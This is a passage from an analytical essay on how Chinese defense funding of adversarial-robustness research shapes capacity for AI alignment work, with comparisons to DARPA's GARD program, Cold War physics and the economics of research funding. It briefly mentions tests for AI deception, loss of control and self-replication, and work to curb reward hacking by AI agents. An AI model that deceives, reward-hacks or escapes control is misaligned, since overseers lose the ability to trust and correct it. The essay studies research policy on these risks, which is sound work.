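Counting former robustness researchers who now do alignment doesn't show how many of them are there because of defense money.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose defense grants support 100 researchers and 15 of them later work on alignment. If 10 of the 100 would have done so without the grants, the money added 5 alignment researchers, not 15. In general,

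$$\text{researchers added} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

where $A_{\text{with}}$ is the number who do alignment after receiving the money and $A_{\text{without}}$ is the number who would have done it otherwise.

The total of 5 can combine gains and losses. Perhaps 7 of the 15 entered AI research only because a grant paid for their training, while the other 8 would have worked on alignment regardless. Another 2 would also have chosen alignment but stayed with radar images because their grants funded that work. The money would then have added 7 people to alignment and kept 2 out of it, for a net gain of 5.

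With different invented numbers, the net effect is negative. Suppose again that 15 of the 100 end up in alignment, but the grants brought in only 3 of them and kept 8 others out of the field. Without the grants, 12 of the 15 would still have worked on alignment, and so would those 8, for a total of 20. The grants therefore leave the field with 5 fewer researchers, although someone who counted only the 15 would think the program had succeeded.

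Delay can also turn a gain into a loss. Over ten years in the first example, 10 people would start alignment work after three years without the grants and do seven years each, for a total of 70 years of work. With the grants, 15 people would start after six years and do four years each, for a total of 60. If the most important alignment problems will arise soon, the delay may matter more than the five extra people.

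No one knows the real numbers. The effect at Tsinghua seems to have been small, because the defense grant went to a group that already had plenty of support. Its two defense-funded papers from 2019 and its two papers from 2020 without defense funding all list the same national research grant and the same NSFC grant. The group had also published its momentum attack before either defense-funded paper, with no defense funder listed. The defense grant probably helped with work the group would have done in some form anyway.

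This is uncertain without the grant amounts. A large defense grant could have paid for several students, and civilian funders might have cut their support if the group had relied on them alone. The effect could also be larger at a less famous university, where a research group might depend on a single grant to exist.

A better estimate would compare applicants who narrowly won defense grants with those who narrowly missed the same grants. The two groups should be similar, so a difference in how many later worked on alignment would probably be due to the money. This would require Chinese defense funders to release the names and scores of rejected applicants, which seems unlikely. Comparing robustness researchers whose early papers list a defense grant with those whose early papers don't would be easier but less reliable, since funders may choose people who already have different interests.

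### The cost of changing topic

Whether funding keeps researchers on a topic depends partly on how much it costs to get them to switch. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated this cost for biomedical scientists in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). The US National Institutes of Health lets scientists propose their own topics for most grants but sometimes invites applications on a topic it chooses. Myers used these invitations to make his estimate.

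It took a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic. But the invitations seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

If the same is true of AI research in China, a defense agency would have to pay a lot to pull someone away from alignment, so modest grants probably go mostly to people who already work on something close to what the agency wants. That weakens the case for lock-in. But an alignment funder would also have to pay a lot to move a specialist in camouflage patterns to the study of deceptive models, which strengthens it. The researchers who did move mostly went to closely related topics, such as from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots, and then to making chatbots refuse harmful requests.

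Researchers may find it easier to change topics within machine learning than within biomedicine, because the same programming skills and many of the same computers serve different topics. But experiments on large language models can require far more computing power than experiments on image classifiers, and a small university group may not have it. Myers's result therefore supports the idea that changing topics is costly in general, but it doesn't show how costly the change would be for Chinese robustness researchers.

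Someone who wants to make the change also needs a job. According to EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argued in an October 2026 essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have few full-time positions and "basically no money". Donors in China gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but nobody has published how much went to AI safety. Foreign nonprofits can't easily fill the gap, because Chinese law requires them to register an office or work through a Chinese partner.

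Corvino believes that these conditions favor people at established institutions. For most robustness researchers, moving into alignment probably means persuading their current university to support it or finding a job at a company. Companies may be creating more of these jobs. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking by AI agents. A professor with a secure post and several civilian grants, like those at Tsinghua, can change topic without an offer from a company, but a doctoral student funded only by a defense project has much less choice until the project ends.

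## Do the institutions carry over?

Researchers who are free to move into alignment still need an institution that can support the work. Frontier alignment research requires access to strong models, computing power, jobs that last longer than a single grant, freedom to publish, and contact with the companies that build the models. A defense-funded security laboratory can provide some of these. But the Chinese organizations that now lead frontier safety work grew mostly out of civilian ministries, universities and, for technical standards, cybersecurity and police agencies.

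### What a laboratory has to provide

Strong models are the easiest to obtain. In September 2026 Concordia AI described China as open-sourcing its best AI models, which means anyone can download their weights. The Fudan team that tested self-replication worked with downloaded models, and a security laboratory could do the same. But researchers need a developer's cooperation to change how it trains its next model or to test that model before release.

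Computing power is harder to get. The largest grants in SASTIND's 2018 call, worth about $700,000, are enough for experiments on image classifiers and small language models, but not for training a large language model. Peng Cheng Lab, which has close military links, is better equipped and has helped train advanced Chinese models. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites, as an example of the lab's safety-related research, a paper on model watermarks, which help owners prove that a copied model is theirs. The lab has the hardware for alignment research, but this example of its work protects ownership of a model and doesn't change how the model tends to behave.

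Universities and state laboratories, not short defense grants, provide long-term posts. A grant mainly influences what the people in those posts work on. Freedom to publish varies by project. Even the titles of some defense projects are secret, but the Tsinghua group published both of its defense-funded papers.

Contact with developers is probably the hardest thing for a defense-funded laboratory to offer. The British and American AI safety institutes work with companies to test models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. The PLA also deals with many AI companies, but mostly buys finished products from them. It therefore has no obvious influence over how they train general-purpose models, and a university laboratory with a PLA grant has even less.

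### Shanghai AI Laboratory and the national association

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which coauthors about a tenth of China's frontier safety papers, is a government-backed institute that mainly supports the AI industry. Safety is not its stated focus, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Still, some of its tests come from robustness research. OpenCompass, its widely used model evaluation platform, includes AdvGLUE, the altered-text benchmark whose scores tend to rise with capability.

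The laboratory's other tests include SALAD-Bench, which checks whether a chatbot will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons or try to manipulate people, and FLAMES, which tests how well models' answers in Chinese match human values. These projects show that a civilian institute can build frontier safety tests without starting as a security laboratory. The laboratory's government backing is well documented, but a defense grant for its safety work is not.

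The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions. Its main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University.

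Its founders came from computer science, public policy and diplomacy. They include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is closely connected to the association. Singer and colleagues trace it to Chinese scientists who began to worry about catastrophic AI risks in the late 2010s. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes in 2023, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's counterpart. A network spared the government from choosing between them.

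One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), does have ties to the defense industry. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, offers testing services to the military industry, and helps develop products from "military-civilian innovation". Singer and colleagues call it the most surprising member because it has little connection with AI, and suggest that it may be there to coordinate the others or to represent industry. Its membership therefore doesn't show that methods from defense testing have reached the association.

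The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), another member, is a civilian body funded by the city of Beijing and the Ministry of Science and Technology. It helped fund Tsinghua's robustness research on adversarial distributional training, and it also develops large models and hosts meetings on catastrophic risk. Its model-testing platform, FlagEval, checks whether models help with crimes or cyberattacks and whether they slander the Communist Party. In late 2024, FlagEval had no test of whether a model could cause harm autonomously.

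The association has raised the subject's profile in China. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the association hosted the conference's first plenary session focused on AI safety. That gives alignment researchers an audience among officials, but not the computers or jobs they need.

### Testing and standards

CAICT, the think tank that recommended a larger "talent corps" for AI security, is the clearest example of how an institution can move from security testing toward alignment. It has evaluated AI systems since 2018. The first version of its AI Safety Benchmark, from 2024, covered harmful content, adversarial attacks and application safety. The second, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and tests of AI agents. AI Safety in China calls this update the most comprehensive overhaul of the tests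 so far.

CAICT's published results are narrower. In 2025 it released results only on hallucinations, where a model makes things up, and on the security of coding models. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. Companies choose whether to take part. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, they register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicizes the results. A good score is useful advertising, but a company that expects its model to fail a test for deception has little reason to sign up.

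CAICT answers to a civilian ministry, so this is carry-over within the civilian state. The new benchmark also doesn't mean the state as a whole had made alignment its priority. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 on another state-led benchmark, which addressed data leaks and hallucinations.

Of these institutions, the standards committee TC260 has the strongest background in security. Its full name refers to cybersecurity, and until 2026 the group that handled most of its AI safety work also dealt with quantum computing. In March 2026 it set up a separate AI safety working group, WG9. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who has publicly warned of loss of control over AI.

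Three of the four vice-chairs come from security bodies: the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The fourth is from CAICT. This is strong evidence that security institutions help shape China's AI safety standards. It isn't evidence of military involvement, because the police and civilian cybersecurity agencies are separate from the PLA.

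At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognizing each other's test results. The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more practical. They included grading the security of AI applications, protecting personal data, and setting standards for AI agents, "guardrails" and chatbots that act like people. Work on agents or guardrails could cover misaligned behavior, but the list doesn't include deception or loss of control. The vice-chairs' experience probably suits these priorities better than it suits testing for hidden goals.

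### Who pays for independent work

Money from outside the state might support research that neither security agencies nor companies want, but Corvino argued in an October 2026 essay that China has little such money for AI safety. According to EconoTimes, he dates the growth of modern Chinese charity to after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and calls the 2016 Charity Law a milestone.

Charitable donations also come mostly from companies, which gave 77 percent of the about 151 billion yuan that social organizations and Red Cross bodies received in 2023. Individuals gave 22 percent. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. A foreign nonprofit can fund a temporary project, but only through a Chinese partner's bank account. None of these figures measures what independent safety researchers receive, so "basically no money" is Corvino's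 own judgment.

In the United States, one donor can sustain a laboratory. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. That is about 50 times the largest grant in SASTIND's 2018 call. But American philanthropy isn't independent of the AI industry either. Stan links Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding to the stock market listings of two AI companies.

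Some Chinese safety firms earn money from regulation instead. Corvino reports in an earlier ChinaTalk essay, *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, that a company must register with the internet regulator, write a safety report of more than 100 pages and block at least 10,000 terms before it offers a chatbot to the public. When he posed as a student with a start-up, vendors offered to handle the paperwork for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000).

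RealAI, where Zhu Jun and Dong Yinpeng of the Tsinghua group held posts, sells adversarial testing, robustness evaluation and monitoring, and its services also cover loss-of-control scenarios. It has a cooperation agreement with the AI company SenseTime. Robustness skills have therefore reached an institution in direct contact with developers, although there is no evidence that defense money helped build the company.

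Companies buy such services largely because the law requires registration, and ChinaTalk notes that regulators have focused on political and social content. Demand for deeper testing may therefore stay limited. Corvino thinks this could change if companies became criminally liable for what their AI agents do, because they would then need evaluators who can find real failures.

Because independent money is scarce, a researcher who can't turn to a foundation may need a grant from a military or security body to do a project at all. If so, a yuan of defense money would add more capacity than it would in a country with many donors, and the funding agency's choice of topic would matter more.

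The weakness of this argument is that civilian state money may fill the gap. The NSFC has some grant programs relevant to AI safety, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes, and 20 of the 28 key groups in Concordia AI's count are at universities. A lack of philanthropy makes state money more important, but it doesn't show that the defense part is decisive. That depends on how much of the funding comes from defense and what would happen without it, and both are unknown.

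Companies are another alternative. ByteDance's research unit, Seed, announced a department for alignment and "preparedness" in October 2026. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports that it will be the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory. Seed is looking for ten researchers worldwide and promises long-term investment, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Such a team can offer strong models, computing power and contact with developers, which a defense-funded university laboratory mostly can't. The team's freedom to publish will depend on the company.

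These alternatives mainly help people who fit into a university, a state institute or a company, but some organizations outside those institutions are growing. In spring 2026 Concordia AI expected seven new staff over the following months, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a visitor's account, mentions the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing that July.

### What defense ties cost

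Secrecy is the most direct drawback. Researchers were able to break the Tsinghua group's defense, and many others, because the defenses were public. If a defense laboratory kept secret a method for detecting deception, fewer people could find its flaws. Secrecy can be justified for some tests, such as those that contain instructions for making a weapon, but that doesn't justify hiding a whole research program.

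Defense ties also limit foreign contact. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* rates Peng Cheng Lab lower as a partner because of them, even though the lab's director shares foreign institutes' concerns about AI accidents. The survey cites CSET research on the lab's role in China's cyber ranges, which are facilities for practicing cyberattack and defense. Civilian bodies can have a similar problem. The survey calls the internet regulator an undesirable partner because of its central role in censorship.

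American export controls add a legal obstacle. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that can't receive controlled American goods, software or technology without a license. The list includes Beihang University and several other members of the Seven Sons. Staff at a listed university can still read published research, but they can't easily buy advanced American equipment, and American partners may decline to work with them to avoid legal trouble.

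Civilian funding doesn't guarantee that an institution will stay off the list. In March 2025 the department added BAAI, alleging that it supported China's military modernization. The allegation comes from a rival government and is not a record of a defense grant, but the listing can still cut BAAI off from equipment and partners.

Losing American chips may matter less than it seems, because Beijing is trying to do without them. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Chinese authorities see foreign chips as a vulnerability and will accept weaker domestic ones for a time. An alignment group still has less computing power until domestic chips catch up, even if the tradeoff suits the government.

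### The House report on research ties

In September 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report on Pentagon-funded research. The committee counted about 1,400 papers published over two years that had both Pentagon funding and Chinese partners. It said more than half involved organizations linked to China's defense research and industry.

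The figure shows that a Chinese institution's defense ties had not ruled out work with Americans. It doesn't measure Chinese military spending on AI research, because the defense money in question was American. It also doesn't measure how much work was done on robustness or alignment, because the papers covered many fields. And since the papers were published, the count alone doesn't show that the Chinese partners learned anything beyond what everyone could read. The greater harm to Chinese laboratories may come later, if American universities decide that a partner with defense links isn't worth a congressional inquiry.

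A second report, Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), raised similar concerns about surveillance. It summarizes an investigation of Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is separate from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The two had written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020, some with American or British government funding. Links to state security don't automatically exclude someone from international work on AI risk, since Zhejiang Lab's director, Wang Jian, joined the United Nations' scientific panel on AI in February 2026 in a personal capacity.

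### Research ties that continued

Chinese and foreign experts continued to work together on safety in 2025 and 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI among its contributors. Duan Yawen, also of Concordia AI, coauthored *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents the safety features of AI agents already in use.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading researchers from China and the West five times since October 2023, most recently in London, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Their joint assessments concern technical questions. Separately, American and Chinese experts published a glossary of AI terms in national security in 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It sets the two countries' definitions side by side, which helps with words like *anquan*.

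Other contacts were meetings rather than research. Three Americans went to China in spring 2026 to discuss loss of control (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, *Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). In October a Concordia AI delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco (Maxwell, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*, 2026). Such meetings can spread ideas and build trust, but they don't give a Chinese laboratory better models or more computers.

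The Chinese participants in these projects came mainly from universities, civilian institutes and Concordia AI. This is only weak evidence that laboratories lose foreign partners when they have defense ties, because the organizers wanted people who already worked on frontier safety, and few defense-funded laboratories do.

Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed in May 2026 to set up an official AI dialogue. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes this as the promised end of a two-year freeze. In mid-November MacCarthy still expected safety talks before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

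Such talks may need people with security experience. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institutional structure that combines the technical ability to test models with authority over national security. In China, civilian institutes have more of the technical ability, while security agencies have more of the authority. Researchers who have worked for both could help them cooperate, and some may have trained on defense grants. But they would need permission to discuss their work with foreigners, and a defense project's secrecy rules can rule that out.

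## What defense money did to research in the United States

American defense agencies have paid for a large share of the country's science since the Second World War, and historians and economists have had decades to study the effects. The Pentagon has also funded a program on adversarial robustness. The American record is therefore a partial test of both the argument that Chinese defense money builds capacity other fields can use and the argument that it locks researchers into military problems.

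### A Pentagon program on robustness

In February 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the Pentagon, launched the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program. DARPA (2019) introduced it with the example of a self-driving car whose software mistook an altered stop sign for a 45-mph speed limit sign, and called such attacks an "acute safety challenge".

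DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), asked for a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses against whole classes of attack, and realistic tests to compare the defenses. DARPA planned 48 months of work in three phases, starting around December 2019. Teams that built defenses had to protect software that interprets still images, as well as software that interprets either audio or video. Text was optional.

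DARPA planned to score each defense on how much of the accuracy lost to an attack it restored, using two measures:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \text{gain over existing defense} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

Here $N$ is the model's accuracy without an attack, and $P$ is its accuracy under attack with no defense. $B$ is its accuracy under the same attack with an existing defense, and $M$ is its accuracy with the new one. Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90 to 10 percent, an existing defense raises it to 30 percent, and a new defense raises it to 50 percent. The new defense has restored half of the lost accuracy, twice as much as the existing one. DARPA cited the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues as an example of an existing defense.

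By the end of the program, DARPA wanted image defenses to restore more than 95 percent of the accuracy lost to attack and to gain more than three times as much as the existing defense. In the example, that would mean more than 86 percent accuracy under attack. For sound and video, it wanted more than 100 times the existing gain, which is achievable in practice only where the existing defense restores less than about 1 percent of the loss.

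These targets look very ambitious in hindsight. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison is 75 percent accurate under attack. If an ordinary model is 95 percent accurate without an attack and nearly always wrong under one, the robust model recovers about 79 percent of the lost accuracy. The comparison is rough because DARPA wanted larger images and a wider range of attacks, but both make the targets harder to meet.

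Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said in March 2024 that GARD had built state-of-the-art defenses and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of the tools. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports his remarks but gives no scores against the program's targets. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. Intel, which led a team with Georgia Tech, described its part as a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort. These figures do not show the program's total cost.

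### What GARD left behind

GARD's clearest legacy is free software. DARPA's *GARD* page lists products including a testbed called Armory, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and a set of images for studying printed patches. They came from researchers at IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago and two defense-oriented organizations, MITRE and Two Six Technologies. IBM had started its toolbox outside the program, according to DARPA (2021), so in that case defense money extended an existing tool.

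People inside and outside the military still use this software. *Armory-library*, the testbed's successor, includes a sample exercise in attacking a food-photo classifier. IBM and the Chief Digital and AI Office also made a version of IBM's toolbox for military uses such as drones and surveillance, as *DATAWorks* describes. Alignment researchers can download these tools, but they mostly concern perception.

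The call for proposals supports the lock-in argument in one respect. DARPA put "agent models", game theory and AI strategy out of scope unless a team could show that methods from these areas helped with GARD's own problems. It also barred teams from inventing new attacks for their research and told them to use published ones. The teams therefore had to keep their work close to the problem of deceptive inputs during the four years when chatbots became the main concern of many safety researchers. However, DARPA did let teams study how to defend systems with substantial autonomy.

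In other respects GARD resembled civilian research. DARPA excluded attacks on military systems and the use of military data, and it didn't expect to restrict publication. It also barred any organization from both building defenses and running the testbed, so that none would evaluate its own work. This kind of independent testing isn't specific to image classifiers, and alignment researchers need it too.

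It is harder to say whether GARD's researchers later worked on frontier safety, because DARPA's page names organizations but not people. Google develops frontier models, so some of the program's skills were inside a frontier company from the start, but this doesn't show that anyone used them for alignment. Finding out would require matching the names and grant numbers in GARD papers with those in later papers on language models, the same kind of check that linked the Tsinghua group to a defense grant. Carnegie Mellon would be a natural place to look, since Zico Kolter's group there helped develop randomized smoothing, but being a well-known robustness researcher isn't evidence of GARD funding.

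DARPA has continued to fund work on reliable AI. The president's budget request for fiscal 2025 included another $310 million for AI Forward, a DARPA initiative on "trustworthy" AI for national security and other societal needs. That is 31 times the last annual request for GARD. But AI Forward covers much more than security, and the request doesn't show how much would go to defenses against attack or to aligning frontier models.

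### The dispute over Cold War physics

GARD ended too recently to show how decades of military funding affect a field. American physics after 1945 provides a much longer record, and historians disagree about how the funding affected it.

Paul Forman argued in 1987 that military patronage changed what American physicists studied and what they counted as knowledge. As La Vie des idées (2022) summarizes his view, physicists turned from trying to understand the laws of nature to pursuing technical feats and "gadgets."

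Forman's evidence includes detailed funding figures, which Kaiser, a historian of physics at MIT, explains in a lecture (Kaiser 2020). American funding for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. Defense-related agencies supplied 96 percent of it in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, even though the government had created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950. These shares include funding from the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex. Counting that funding as defense money involves the same sort of judgment as counting SASTIND's grants that way.

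Kaiser shows that during the boom, the number of physics PhDs awarded each year grew twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined. Population growth can't explain this, because the share of Americans in their late twenties was falling. The GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, helped every field, but Kaiser attributes the extra growth in physics to deliberate policies and incentives. The number of new physics PhDs later fell more sharply than in any other field, which suggests that capacity built this quickly can be fragile.

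In *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), Daniel Kevles agrees with Forman that defense-related agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957. But he argues that physics had no undistorted form to depart from, and cites the range of work that flourished under those agencies. That work included microelectronics and quantum electronics (the field that produced the laser), which were directly useful to the military, but also high-energy particle physics.

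*Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) examines the papers of individual physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, two fields that supporters of Forman's view often cite. It finds that physicists who worked on military devices also worked on fundamental questions. This counts against the simple story that defense money turned scientists into engineers, although it can't show what they would have studied with other funding.

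Nonlinear optics is the study of how materials respond to very intense light. According to Physics Today, a 2015 article by Benjamin Wilson traces the field to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. This origin fits Forman's account, because a military problem shaped the research, and also Kevles's, because the result was a new branch of physics.

Oceanography gives the lock-in argument better support. After the war, the US Navy spent heavily on studying the deep sea, where its submarines operated. Naomi Oreskes concludes in *Science on a Mission* (2021) that this money both helped and constrained the science, creating what Harvard's Department of the History of Science calls "important domains of knowledge" and lasting "domains of ignorance". Watkins and Ohnesorge, who reviewed the book, find its case studies careful and compelling. But neglected questions leave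 few documents, so this harm is hard to measure even with good archives.

Kevles's reply is less effective against the lock-in argument about AI than it was against Forman. Anyone who claims that defense money distorted physics needs some idea of what physics should have been. The lock-in argument depends only on the claim that one set of problems matters more than another for preventing a catastrophe. People can dispute that claim without imagining a pure form of AI research.

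The physicists' careers also show why a researcher's grant list is a poor guide to what that person can do. Someone who improves a laser for the military can learn things about light that are useful elsewhere. Researchers who study why one altered image fools many networks may also learn things useful outside defense. The physics record can't show whether anyone will apply that knowledge to alignment.

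### Does defense money displace other research?

Defense grants could reduce other research by drawing away the people who would have done it. They could also increase it, for example by paying for a laboratory that a company then uses for its own projects. Economists call the first effect "crowding out" and the second "crowding in".

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, measured which effect was stronger, using data on 26 industries in the wealthy countries of the OECD over 23 years and on French companies from 1980 to 2015. Governments may give money to industries that are already growing, which would make a simple comparison misleading. They therefore used changes in national defense budgets, which mostly reflect wars, elections and terrorist attacks rather than the prospects of any one industry.

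Aerospace always depends on defense money much more than textiles do, so a military buildup should raise public research funding much more in aerospace. If private research in aerospace then also grows faster than usual, the defense money is a likely cause. Moretti and colleagues predicted each industry's defense funding from the national total and the industry's fixed share, and used the prediction to estimate the effect on private research. Their preferred estimate for the relationship was

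$$\ln(\text{private research}) = 0.518 \times \ln(\text{government research a year earlier}) + \text{other factors}$$

where both kinds of research are amounts of money and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research therefore leads to about 5 percent more privately funded research. In 2002, for example, defense research worth $3.03 billion in American aerospace led to an estimated $1.95 billion of additional private research, or about 64 cents for each public dollar. For the United States as a whole, Moretti and colleagues estimate that private research was $85 billion higher than it would have been with no defense research at all.

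When defense money increased research in a US industry, companies in the same industry in other countries also did more research. German chemical companies, for instance, did more when defense money increased research in the US chemical industry. This is evidence against the view that secrecy keeps nearly all the benefits of defense research inside the military.

The result partly supports the hopeful argument. It shows that defense money tends to increase total private research in an industry, but not what that research is about, and a company that spends more on image recognition has done nothing for alignment. Moretti and colleagues also warn that they didn't compare defense research with other public research, so a civilian program might have done more for the same money.

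They also explain that crowding out is likely when the number of specialists in a field can't grow quickly, because new money then mainly moves the existing ones around. Frontier alignment may be such a field, since it is new and few people can do it. An average across 26 industries could therefore be too optimistic an estimate for a large defense program that recruited from the same small group of AI researchers.

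### Open and prescribed topics

The effects of defense money may depend on who chooses the topic. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Opening up Military Innovation*, using US Air Force research grants to small companies. Traditionally the Air Force prescribed a narrow topic, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology the Air Force might need.

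Three evaluators scored each application, and the companies above a cutoff won. Howell and colleagues compared those just above the cutoff with those just below it, because the two groups should be very similar apart from the award. Their main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won a grant from the program. They followed the companies until early 2023.

| Outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning an award on a prescribed topic |
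|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside the grant program | +11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | No effect |
| Any new patent | +8.9 points | Negative, but only weakly significant |
| Highly original patent | +7 points | No effect |
| Further grants from the same program | No effect | Positive, but only weakly significant |

The open awards did better even though they were worth about $50,000 each, a third as much as the others. The estimates are very uncertain, so their exact sizes matter less than the pattern.

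Open competitions attracted different companies, which were younger on average and more often based in places like Silicon Valley. To check whether this explained the results, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied for a prescribed topic before entering an open competition. Among them, an open award still raised the chance of a later defense contract by 15 percentage points. Prescribed topics also led to more patents when they were less specific. Both results suggest that freedom to choose the topic mattered in itself. Rathje works for the Air Force, but the cutoff method makes it hard for an evaluator or a researcher to favor one kind of award.

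Howell and colleagues call the result in the table's last row "lock-in", meaning that a grant mainly helps a company win more grants from the same program. This is narrower than the lock-in of a research agenda, because a company could change its topic with each grant. But winning repeatedly can help an agenda persist, since a group that depends on grants with prescribed topics has little reason to develop work that another funder would want.

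Open awards can also pull researchers toward the military. Anduril, a military technology start-up, won its first government contract through an open competition in 2019 and had received at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023. Howell and colleagues count this as a success because the Air Force wanted new suppliers. A similar move into military work by a robustness group would be a loss for someone who hoped the group would take up alignment. An open call gives researchers more freedom, but a defense agency still decides which proposals to fund.

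SASTIND's 2018 call combined both approaches by letting universities with the smallest grants choose their own topics. If the Air Force result applies to China, those small grants are more likely than the large ones to produce skills that are useful elsewhere. However, the Air Force study covers American companies and commercial results, and university groups may respond to different incentives.

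### What applies to China

The closest parallel is between individual scientists. American physicists worked on military devices and fundamental questions at the same time, and the Tsinghua group combined a defense grant with civilian funding for similar work. In both cases, defense money didn't prevent people from doing other research. GARD was also temporary, like the Chinese grants. Its researchers needed new money after four years, which gave them a chance to change subject, even if changing was difficult.

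American physics in 1954 probably depended much more on defense money than Chinese AI does. Defense-related agencies supplied 96 percent of the money for basic research, so a physicist could hardly avoid them. Chinese robustness researchers evidently have other choices, since many of their papers list only civilian funders. The defense share of funding for the Chinese field is unknown, but unless it is far higher than those papers suggest, the military has less power over the research agenda than it had in American physics.

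Publication rules, however, are looser in the United States. American policy is to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and DARPA listed publications among the results it expected from GARD's defense teams. SASTIND's grants come with secrecy rules, although the Tsinghua group was able to publish. The estimates by Moretti and colleagues come from OECD countries, which don't include China. If a larger share of defense research is secret in China than in those countries, less of it will reach civilian researchers than the estimates imply.

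Researchers who leave a defense program also have more options in the United States than in China, where far less independent funding is available. One philanthropic funder gave Redwood Research a $36 million grant, more than three times what the Pentagon requested for GARD in the program's last funded year.

The most important difference may be how easily researchers can move into frontier companies. GARD brought researchers from Google and Intel into the same program as university teams, and DARPA didn't require anyone to find a military user for the results. SASTIND required civilian project leaders to partner with one, so Chinese researchers on its projects are more likely to make contacts at a weapons manufacturer than at a company that trains chatbots. But Tsinghua's links with RealAI show that Chinese researchers have other routes into the AI industry.

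## Does the money lock in a focus on attacks and perception?

GARD kept its teams on one problem for four years and then ended. An agenda that ends when its grant does isn't locked in, however narrow it was. Lock-in requires three conditions:

1. The agenda persists even though another would be more valuable.
2. Leaving it is costly for the researchers.
3. The funding is what keeps them there.

If researchers could easily leave a field but prefer to stay, the field has an emphasis, but they aren't locked in. And if leaving is hard for reasons unrelated to defense money, ending that money wouldn't make it easier.

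Suppose a research group would gain $G$ by moving to alignment. The move has an ordinary cost $c$, which includes learning new methods and paying for computing time. It also has an extra cost $m$ that exists only because of defense money, such as the future grants the group would give up. Defense money holds the group in place only if

$$c < G < c + m$$

With $c$ = 3, $m$ = 4 and $G$ = 5, the group stays only because of the defense money. If $G$ were 2, it would stay even without the money, and if $G$ were 8, it would move despite the money. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones for Chinese groups, but the example shows that a group can receive a lot of defense money without being locked in by it.

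### Has the focus persisted?

In a February 2022 talk, a research analyst at Concordia AI said that many Chinese AI safety researchers worked on areas like robustness and interpretability rather than problems closer to alignment, such as specifying goals.

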